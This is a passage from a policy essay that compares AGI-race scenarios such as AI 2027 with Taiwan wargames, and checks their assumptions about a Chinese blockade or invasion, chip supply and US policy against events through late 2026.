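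The 2032 crisis is the closest to the AGI scenarios. Chinese AI research is doing worse than officially reported, partly because political purges have caught several leading researchers and others have left the country. The armed forces fear that the United States will have a large lead in military AI by the middle of the century, and Chinese leaders fear that American troops will soon have a permanent base in Taiwan. Deciding that it is "now or never", they attack Taiwan and American bases from Australia to Hawaii, and fire a cruise missile at the US West Coast.

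The specialists thought this was out of character, because they expected Chinese leaders to be cautious and to care most about the Communist Party's survival. They thought China would probably begin with a blockade, move to air and missile strikes if that failed, and invade only as a last resort. It might pause between these steps to see whether Taiwan gave in, and would try to keep other countries out. In AGI scenarios where China goes straight from losing the race to invading Taiwan, it therefore skips the steps these specialists considered most likely.

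The specialists discussed the technological motive only briefly. Boyd and colleagues thought falling behind would logically affect China's confidence in its long-term prospects. But they warned that each government knows only part of what the other's researchers are doing and can easily be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Officials who report only good news make this worse. In an AI race, Chinese leaders could overestimate their own progress and wait, or overestimate the Americans' progress and attack unnecessarily.

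The workshop also suggests that China's ability to invade successfully may peak around 2030, although an invasion would still be very risky. Based on forecasts of chip production, a cut-off would also look best for China near that time. Both estimates are uncertain, but they give Beijing two reasons to see the years just before 2030 as its best chance to attack.

### Planning the attack from Beijing's side

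In August 2025, 25 specialists met at Syracuse University to plan an attack on Taiwan as Chinese leaders might. War on the Rocks' *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (2025) suggests that American planners may misread China when they concentrate on huge landings and early strikes on American bases. The Syracuse exercise pointed to ways of gaining control of Taiwan with much less force. One option that the players debated was a limited missile barrage followed by an ultimatum, according to an excerpt in Isegoria's *Why start a war with America when you might avoid one?*

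The Syracuse exercise was about gaining control of Taiwan, so its players had no reason to target chip exports. To get Taiwan to surrender, China might spare the fabs and try to keep the United States from intervening. It would want a very different attack if its main purpose were to win the AI race. It would then have to stop chip exports to slow American AI, which would hurt the United States immediately and give it a reason to intervene.

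### Intervention, speed and nuclear weapons

The IISS workshop gives some evidence about American intervention, though the evidence is specialists' opinions. In the 2027 blockade scenario, the specialists expected the United States and Japan either to make a quick political deal with Beijing or to break the blockade by force. They were less sure that European or Southeast Asian countries would join. If Taiwan seemed to be at fault for sinking the carrier, a Western coalition might not hold together. In the 2032 crisis scenario, they assumed that China's military plans already allowed for American and Japanese intervention, so the threat of it would not deter China much.

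The Schar Strategic Gaming Project's *Crisis Simulation*, a game for graduate students at George Mason University, had teams for the United States, Taiwan and Japan. The United States has traditionally refused to say whether it would defend Taiwan, and in the game this strategic ambiguity made all sides less certain about what would happen. The organizers designed the crisis to begin with a quarantine and end with a direct attack, so the game doesn't show that a real quarantine would escalate.

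The two kinds of game also run at very different speeds. Each turn of an AI race exercise covers one to three months, while the losses in CSIS's invasion games came in about three weeks. An entire war could therefore fit within one turn of the AI exercise, and the facilitator might have to decide the result in a few minutes. A blockade could last for several turns and would give governments more time to negotiate, which is easy to overlook when a story covers the blockade in one sentence.

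The invasion games are less informative about nuclear war than their detailed loss figures might suggest. CSIS left nuclear weapons out, and Boyd and colleagues assumed that China would at first plan to use only conventional forces. These choices about what to study are not evidence that a war would stay conventional.

CSIS later ran 15 games with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which players could use nuclear weapons. The pressure to use them was greatest when a Chinese invasion was failing and defeat might threaten the Communist Party's rule. American teams had more success offering China a way out than making nuclear threats. When this failed and players used nuclear weapons, the results were catastrophic.

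The finding is worrying for an AI race because the General Secretary in *AI 2027* already fears for his government, and losing a war over Taiwan would give him a second reason to think the Party might not survive. In the slowdown ending, the American president expects that he can make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. The CSIS games suggest that he might be right if he offered terms the Chinese leadership could accept, but that insisting on complete victory would carry a serious risk of nuclear use.

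### What players and facilitators put into the results

Games are useful when nobody knows how the parts of a problem fit together, which is why Smith and colleagues use them. Players may find options that the designers missed, or misunderstand each other in ways that real governments might. Designers can also change one assumption and rerun the game to learn how much that assumption matters, as CSIS did with Japan's role. Researchers studying a US-China clash in the Taiwan Strait varied how accurate a new automatic weapon was, how well its crew was trained, and how China reacted after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

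Games can't give the probability of an invasion. If players invaded Taiwan in 10 of 30 AI race exercises, that wouldn't mean a real race had a one-in-three chance of leading to an invasion, because all 30 games would share a starting point, a set of rules and perhaps a facilitator. The result might only show how often people interested in AI believe a Chinese leader would attack.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) compares how people and an AI model, GPT-4, played members of the US National Security Council in the same crisis. The people consistently escalated and signaled that they were willing to confront China directly. The model played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This shows that different players can take the same crisis in different directions, but one comparison can't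 show that people are generally more aggressive than AI models.

The rules of a wargame can shape its course as much as the players do. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* adapted the AI Futures exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement, who played governments, AI labs, animal agriculture companies and animal advocates. The great powers' moves still overrode the other players' plans. A game built around a race between the United States and China may lead players to concentrate on that rivalry, whatever they came to discuss.

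### Do the two kinds of game agree about escalation?

In these exercises, a government is most dangerous when it expects to lose. In Intelligence Rising, governments that fall behind sometimes attack the one in the lead. In CSIS's nuclear games, the danger of nuclear use was greatest when China's invasion was failing. This supports the AGI scenarios' basic premise that fear of losing can lead a government to attack, but not that China would choose to attack Taiwan in particular.

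The AI Futures Project's summary suggests that many invasions of Taiwan stay limited, while CSIS's invasion games almost always involve a major war between the United States and China. This difference may come only from how the games were designed, because CSIS assumed American intervention and the AI Futures Project has not published how it decides what happens after an invasion.

A game that combined the two approaches could test the scenarios better. It would give Taiwan its own team and start a year or two earlier than the AI Futures exercise, while a blockade could still limit American compute. The American players would decide whether to fight, and detailed combat rules would determine what happened to the fabs.

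## How the assumptions compare with events up to late 2026

By early December 2026, China had neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan. In Yitz's story, China invades in late 2026, so only a few weeks remained for that to happen. The story was already wrong about trade. In it, the United States gets few chips from Taiwan by early 2026, and many American politicians lose interest in the island. But Taiwan's exports to the United States rose 78 percent in 2025, to nearly $200 billion, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026).

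Most of the other scenarios put their crises in 2027 or later, so it is too early to judge their accuracy. But they also rest on assumptions about China's plans, its chips, its leaders' motives and American policy, and there is already evidence about these.

### How 2027 became the expected year

On 9 March 2021, Admiral Philip Davidson, who then commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee. A senator asked how China's recent actions, including its crackdown in Hong Kong and its border conflict with India, affected his timeline for a conflict over Taiwan. Davidson replied that China wanted to supplant the United States as world leader by 2050 and might be moving that date closer. He said Taiwan was "clearly one of their ambitions before then" and that he thought the threat would appear "during this decade, in fact, in the next six years".

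Six years from March 2021 is March 2027, but Davidson didn't name the year in that exchange or claim to know of a plan to invade. He pointed to the ships, aircraft and rockets China was building, and didn't mention AI or chips. He was also there to ask for money, and had just endorsed full funding for a $4.6 billion program to strengthen deterrence in the region. This gave him a reason to stress urgency, though the warning may still have been sincere. His prediction shaped American military strategy and spurred billions of dollars in spending, according to Mint's *How one man's prediction fueled fears of a 2027 Taiwan invasion*.

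The year 2027 has a second origin. In February 2023, William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the hundredth anniversary of their founding. China has never publicly confirmed such an order. The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 refers to a "Centennial Military Building Goal" for 2027. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) highlights the Pentagon's finding that China was still making progress toward the goal despite purges of its military leaders. The Pentagon report also concluded that Chinese leaders expect their forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan before 2028 (Breaking Defense, 2025).

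A deadline for being able to invade is easy to mistake for an invasion date. Liang notes in *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) that a later American assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of what Burns said. General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific and was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021, still plans around 2027. He treats it as a deadline for his own forces to be ready and doesn't forecast a war that year, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

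Davidson now hopes he was wrong. In a podcast interview quoted in Xataka's *En 2021, un almirante lanzó una predicción sobre China*, he suggests that if China doesn't invade, it may be because the United States and its allies took his advice. If so, 2027 passing without an invasion wouldn't show that his warning was mistaken, though this also makes the warning very hard to disprove.

### The expected date moves to 2028

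In March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, concluded in its annual threat assessment that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification (ODNI, 2026). It added that Chinese officials recognize that a landing would be extremely difficult and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

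The public version didn't explain how the agencies reached this view, and it appeared while President Trump was taking a more conciliatory tone toward China, as The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) pointed out. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argued that the assessment understated China's strategy on Taiwan.

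Some of the missing reasoning emerged in October, when The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). US officials and others familiar with American thinking told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was "increasingly unlikely", partly because China's armed forces are behind schedule. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has left the commission that runs the military with only two active members, including Xi, down from seven. China's military exercises shrank in 2025 and recovered somewhat in 2026, but one American official thought Chinese commanders were still dissatisfied. The commanders had also concluded from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion would have to succeed quickly, which requires more preparation.

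The other reason is Taiwan's presidential election in 2028. Some Chinese officials hope it will produce a government more open to unification. If the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth consecutive term, Beijing may consider force more seriously. One of the officials expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty" in that case.

Taiwan's government has moved its estimate in the same direction. In November, Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi said the danger had been postponed and "now we are talking about 2028", according to il Giornale's *Navi da guerra, pontoni d'assalto e lo spettro dell'invasione*. He also thought China was already very well prepared for a large operation, which is hard to reconcile with the American account of delays. Some of the difference may come from what each government wants others to believe, since Taiwan has an interest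 in keeping its allies alert and the Trump administration in calm relations with Beijing.

Several outside experts also reject 2027 as a deadline. In December, the Asia Society, a New York policy and cultural organization, concluded that the factors deterring a large Chinese attack were still working (World Journal, *亞洲協會報告：2027年非北京設定武統台灣期限*). Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, points to the construction boom in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan, where an airport three kilometers from a Taiwan-controlled island is expanding. He doubts that a government expecting war soon would build so much there. This evidence is suggestive at best, because armed forces can also use airports and railways, and a government may invest for the long term while preparing for war.

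None of these officials and experts gave a probability. Manifold traders' earlier estimate of about a 22 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 now looks too high, but the newer assessments don't quite contradict it. American intelligence agencies define "unlikely" in their formal reports as a 20 to 45 percent chance, which includes the traders' figure. However, the officials who spoke to Reuters were probably using the word more loosely, and most readers would take it to mean much less than 45 percent.

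The assumption that China would aim for military readiness in 2027 has held, though its forces may miss the target. The assumption that it would invade that year looks wrong but can't be judged until 2027 ends. The timing in *AI 2027*, where China is only preparing to invade at the end of the year, is still plausible.

### Pressure short of war

A blockade could come sooner than an invasion because it takes less preparation. American and Taiwanese military officials have warned that China could blockade Taiwan within "a matter of hours", according to a report to Congress described in Taipei Times (2025). The report found no sign that China was planning an imminent attack.

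A year later, the commission that wrote it called the next 24 months critical and warned of a growing risk of a quarantine or blockade, according to UDN's *九合一選舉前美國報告示警 兩岸關係進入關鍵24個月* (2026). The commission expects Xi's military strength to keep growing up to 2028 and his confidence that political and economic pressure will bring unification to decline. That would give him a motive to act when peaceful methods stop working, which depends on Taiwanese voters. In *AI 2027*, China turns to force when it can no longer keep up by stealing models and pooling its chips, and Taiwan's elections play no part.

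In 2026 China mostly relied on its coast guard. Since June, its ships have kept up permanent patrols in waters up to 200 nautical miles east of Taiwan and escorted Chinese research vessels there, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Lyle Morris, a former Pentagon official now at the Asia Society, sees this as an attempt to claim legal authority over the area through ordinary law enforcement. If China later wanted to start a quarantine, its ships would already be in place and its claim to police those waters would be familiar.

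China has also tested Taiwan's defenses in the air. In January, a Chinese military surveillance drone flew for four minutes over Pratas, a remote island that Taiwan controls. This was possibly the first confirmed violation of Taiwan's airspace by China's armed forces in decades. Another Chinese drone made at least 23 flights over the South China Sea while transmitting the identities of other aircraft, including a British fighter jet. Experts cited by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission worry that even brief confusion of this kind could delay an American or Japanese response at the start of a war.

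China's naval activity also increased in the autumn. Taiwan's national security chief counted 53 Chinese navy, coast guard and other government ships at sea in late October, more than 100 in early November and 55 on 12 November. But these counts covered waters from Japan to the South China Sea, so they aren't evidence that China was about to surround Taiwan.

China has added pressure on Taiwan in small steps, so the assumption that a crisis would start with a large military move has not held so far. Scenarios that jump from a debate in Beijing to a blockade or an invasion leave out most of these steps. It is too early to tell whether the steps will lead to a blockade.

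### What Huawei and SMIC can make

In *AI 2027*, Huawei supplies China with 2 million chips, equivalent in computing power to 800,000 H100s, in the year to mid-2026. SMIC's capacity is the best check on this figure because SMIC makes most of Huawei's advanced chips.

American Affairs estimates that SMIC has enough of ASML's older machines to process about 70,000 advanced wafers a month at two fabs in Shanghai. New lines at Huawei and Hua Hong, another Chinese company, could bring the total close to 100,000 a month by the end of 2026. The article's upper bound is 3 million AI chips a year, assuming 100,000 wafers with 30 good chips on each.

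At 100,000 wafers a month, China would process the wafers needed to reach that bound in a single month, so the bound holds only if phones and other products take almost all the rest. American Affairs acknowledges that output could be much higher if SMIC used all its advanced tools for AI.

Still, the estimate is close to the 800,000 H100e in *AI 2027*. If each of the 3 million chips matched a Huawei 910C, which the scenario counts as 0.4 H100e, they would supply 1.2 million H100e. But each 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that a fab cuts from a wafer. If the estimate counts dies, China could make only 1.5 million 910Cs, equivalent to 600,000 H100e.

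Memory supply could keep actual production lower. CXMT, the Chinese company closest to making high-bandwidth memory in quantity, has had no access to American chipmaking equipment since January 2025. SMIC also has to divide its wafers among more customers. Several Chinese chip designers can no longer use TSMC because of US restrictions, and SMIC agreed to give them a limited share of its capacity. However, Huawei is building its own fabs in Shenzhen, which might reach commercial production of 7-nanometer chips as early as 2026.

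Chinese chips are roughly as good as *AI 2027* assumed, or slightly worse. The scenario has them three years behind. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. People who work with Huawei's chips repeatedly placed them about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one called them "less than H100". Congressional projections have China making its own equivalent of Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after Nvidia began selling it.

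Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting large numbers of them. At the conference it showed a system of 8,192 chips that work as one computer. Graylin thinks this approach is an expensive but workable way to train models, but is much less effective at making them cheap to run. That could matter a lot in an intelligence explosion, when a country would want to run huge numbers of AI researchers at once.

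The assumption about Huawei's output has held up as a rough estimate of what China's fabs could make. It is not yet possible to judge how many finished chips, with memory attached, reached Chinese data centers.

### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

In *AI 2027*, the rest of China's new compute comes from about 60,000 smuggled Nvidia chips and a million legal imports. Smuggling continues. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two employees of the server maker Super Micro, in a case involving 130 servers that contained Nvidia's B300 chips. Prosecutors allege that the group claimed the servers were for a rented site in Taiwan, although the site lacked the space and power to run them. Customs officers stopped 56 servers, and the other 74 reached buyers in China.

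A server of this type normally holds eight chips, so the buyers got about 600. Even if each chip were worth 7.5 H100e, like the smuggled chips in *AI 2027*, the total would be about 4,400 H100e, or 1 percent of what smuggling supplies in the scenario. About a hundred such operations would have to succeed in a year to match it. The case doesn't show that smuggling is anywhere near that scale, though it could be, because some smuggling goes undetected.

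Legal imports have changed more. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected China to buy weak chips such as Nvidia's H20, which they count as a quarter of an H100, and expected American controls to tighten. The White House instead allowed H20 sales in July 2025, as Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* reported. The United States has since allowed Chinese companies to buy the H200, which does about as much computing as an H100 and has more memory. A million H200s would supply about 1 million H100e, four times the scenario's legal imports and more than its Huawei chips.

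Chinese companies may buy fewer American chips than export rules allow, because Beijing gives them reasons not to. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese processors, and the finance ministry has proposed favoring domestic products in government purchasing, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). American policy could also reverse. An amendment before Congress would write tighter limits on chip exports into law.

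Chinese companies also get compute through partners outside China, a source that isn't among the three in *AI 2027*. Graylin and colleagues report that the companies still train their most advanced models largely this way, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200. They don't need to smuggle the chips because they can use them where they are.

A blockade of Taiwan would not damage the offshore chips that Chinese customers use, but the United States could press the companies that own them to cut those customers off at once. China would then lose part of the compute it already uses as well as its supply of new chips. The calculation that a two-year cut-off would narrow the compute gap assumes that China keeps all its existing compute, so it probably makes an attack look better for China than it would be.

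Offshore computing also makes it harder to check the scenario's estimate that China has 12 percent of the world's AI compute. A data center in a third country that trains a Chinese model counts toward China's share if compute is counted by who uses the chips, but not if it is counted by where they are. SMIC's output and a few smuggling cases don't establish the total either, so the 12 percent figure can't yet be judged. The assumption that American export controls would keep tightening has been wrong so far. If McKinney is right that the controls leave China with less to lose from a war, looser controls should make an attack slightly less attractive.

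### One national project?

In *AI 2027*, China begins to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026 and sends most of its new chips to a single site. China's AI industry has since become more concentrated, but its companies haven't merged into one. The Shanghai conference displayed more than 100 AI models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Graylin reports that its investors expect long-term state support. Yet the heads of several Chinese companies told him they faced no government pressure to stop publishing their models, at a time when Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of the most advanced ones. They would presumably have known about such plans if the state had fully nationalized AI research.

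China's new Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, calls for a national network that sends work to whichever data centers have spare capacity, rather than moving all the country's scarce chips to one place. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant who writes in the DigiChina forum, explains that local governments built many small data centers with little regard for demand. A state-backed research institute estimates that China uses about 28 percent of its cloud computing capacity, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

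If China reached the American rate, it would get about twice as much work from the same machines. The figures cover cloud computing in general, so the gain for AI might be smaller. But even half that gain would help China about as much as two years without Taiwan's chips in the earlier calculation, without risking war.

The assumed single national project has not publicly appeared so far. A secret one might exist, but it would be hard to hide if it took more than 80 percent of China's new AI chips.

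### America's dependence on Taiwan

The hawks in *AI 2027* want to act against Taiwan because TSMC supplies most American AI chips. The United States is trying to reduce this dependence. In early 2026 it reached a trade agreement in which Taiwan committed to at least $250 billion of investment in American chipmaking, energy and AI, and to another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, Taiwanese chip companies can export to the United States without certain tariffs, up to a limit that depends on how much they produce there.

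While a company is building American fabs, it can import chips from Taiwan free of these tariffs up to a limit of 2.5 times the fabs' planned capacity. Once the fabs are finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times. A company whose American fabs could make 100,000 wafers' worth of chips a year could then import 150,000 wafers' worth from Taiwan tariff-free, or 60 percent of the combined total. The limit isn't a forecast and covers all kinds of chips, but it suggests that American officials expect to need large imports from Taiwan even after the new fabs open.

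Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC's Arizona chips have to go to Taiwan for packaging. As long as they do, more output from Arizona won't help much in a blockade.

Taiwan's legislature has to ratify the agreement, and the opposition parties, which hold a majority there, wanted to renegotiate it after the US Supreme Court ruled against the legal basis for many of Trump's tariffs. The largest of them, the Kuomintang, also worries that the deal will hollow out the chip industry and weaken the "silicon shield", the American dependence on Taiwanese chips that is supposed to protect the island. If that dependence lasts until at least 2030, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect, the shield will still be in place at the 2028 election.

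The scenarios leave out Taiwan's own dependence on China. In August 2026, China was delaying shipments to Taiwan of materials that contain germanium and quartz. A Taiwanese executive told Nikkei Asia that the island's chip equipment makers have no other source of quartz that meets their standards, and that the delays were setting them back by months. China can therefore slow Taiwan's chip industry by holding up exports at customs. This would be much less powerful than a blockade, but China can start and stop it easily, and Washington would find it awkward to respond with force.

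The assumption that American AI depends heavily on Taiwan has held, and it will probably remain true through the period covered by *AI 2027*.

### Do Chinese leaders connect AGI with Taiwan?

There is little public evidence that Chinese leaders weigh AI when deciding whether to use force against Taiwan. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence says Beijing will almost certainly consider its military's readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene. It doesn't list AI, though it doesn't present the list as complete. David Finkelstein, a retired US Army officer at the Asia Society, offers six possible reasons why China hasn't attacked, none of them about AI. Five concern China's own politics and military, such as its belief that time is on its side, and the sixth is the risk of American intervention.

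The Five-Year Plan shows how much Chinese leaders care about AI, which it mentions 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. But it refers to AGI only once, in a call to explore "development pathways toward general-purpose AI", and the government's annual work report for 2026 doesn't mention AGI at all. Johanna Costigan, who edited the DigiChina forum, points out that the Chinese term puts more weight on how widely people can use a system than on humanlike intelligence. She concludes that Beijing wants researchers to pursue the idea without making the country's AI strategy depend on it.

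Graylin heard much the same at Chinese AI companies. They define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. They give little priority to the risk of losing control of AI, which persuades the General Secretary to seek a treaty in *AI 2027*.

Chinese contacts asked for Chinese companies to be taken off US restricted lists, and they thought access to TSMC would be easier to get than access to EUV machines. People who hope to become TSMC's customers have a reason to want its fabs to stay open. These contacts don't decide whether China goes to war, but their request fits a country that wants Taiwan's chips for itself better than one that mainly wants to deny them to the United States.

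The best evidence on the other side comes from articles in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, which frequently describe AI as essential to future wars fought with swarms of drones and very fast targeting. Some Chinese officers therefore already believe that a lead in AI could bring a lead on the battlefield, as both governments do in *AI 2027* by August 2027. But the articles are about how to use AI in a war and don't argue that China should start one before America builds AGI.

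The people who directly link AGI to an attack on Taiwan are mostly American. Defense One reported on a congressional hearing in September 2025 where Samuel Hammond, an economist, described a scenario in which Americans build AGI but China puts it into factories and gets the growth. From this and other signs, Defense One inferred that capturing Taiwan might give China a lasting advantage in AI, perhaps large enough to justify a global depression. It noted that Chinese state media increasingly share the view that AGI could arrive by 2029, but it cited no Chinese official who connected this with Taiwan.

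Some officials in Beijing may have considered attacking Taiwan out of fear of AGI without saying so in public. In *AI 2027* the hawks make their case inside the Party, and a government planning a surprise attack would not publish its reasons. Chinese leaders may also change their minds if AI systems improve as fast as they do in the scenario. It is therefore too early to judge whether fear of AGI could lead them to attack. Nothing in China's published plans supports the narrower assumption that its leaders would be reorganizing the country around AGI by mid-2026.

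### What the United States might do

The United States officially takes no position on whether Taiwan and China should unify, but it opposes settling the question by force, as Doshi (2025) explained to a Senate committee. For years, its strategy has been to arm Taiwan well enough to hold out until American and other forces arrive.

In 2026 Trump treated some of that support as negotiable. After visiting Beijing in May, he held off on approving a Taiwan arms package worth about $14 billion and called it a "negotiating chip". When Xi came to Washington in September, Taiwan was not among the main topics, according to Liu. Trump reported only that it had come up and that Xi understood his position. In 2025 Trump had claimed that Xi told him China wouldn't invade while Trump was president. If Xi did promise this, the promise would cover the period through 2028, but nobody could enforce it.

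CNAS had warned in May against making Taiwan an item in trade negotiations, and the delayed arms package suggests that the warning was justified. *AI 2027* does not include this kind of bargaining. Its American president tightens chip controls, takes over rival companies' data centers and refuses a treaty, while the real president has allowed China to buy better chips and postponed weapons for Taiwan. The assumption that Washington would grow steadily more hostile to China as AI advanced has not held so far.

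The American military has continued to prepare for war. Clark's command is rotating troops, equipment and supplies through the region to keep them closer to a possible conflict, and the United States has placed missile units in the Philippines and elsewhere near Taiwan. Japan has also moved closer to involvement. In November 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi described a possible invasion of Taiwan as a "survival threatening situation" for Japan, a classification that could give its armed forces legal grounds to act. China responded with sanctions and canceled flights.

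Beijing therefore has to weigh a US president who seems willing to bargain against a US military that is preparing to fight. American voters' growing dislike of military action abroad adds to the uncertainty. Three of the people who spoke to Reuters thought China might wait for the result of the 2028 US presidential election. An American official disagreed, saying Beijing sees little difference between the two parties on Taiwan.

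The events of 2026 don't yet show whether the United States would fight. They fit Yitz's assumption that it would stay out about as well as they fit CSIS's assumption that it would intervene. The answer might differ for a blockade and an invasion, and it might depend on who is president, since a crisis in 2028 could begin under Trump and continue under his successor.
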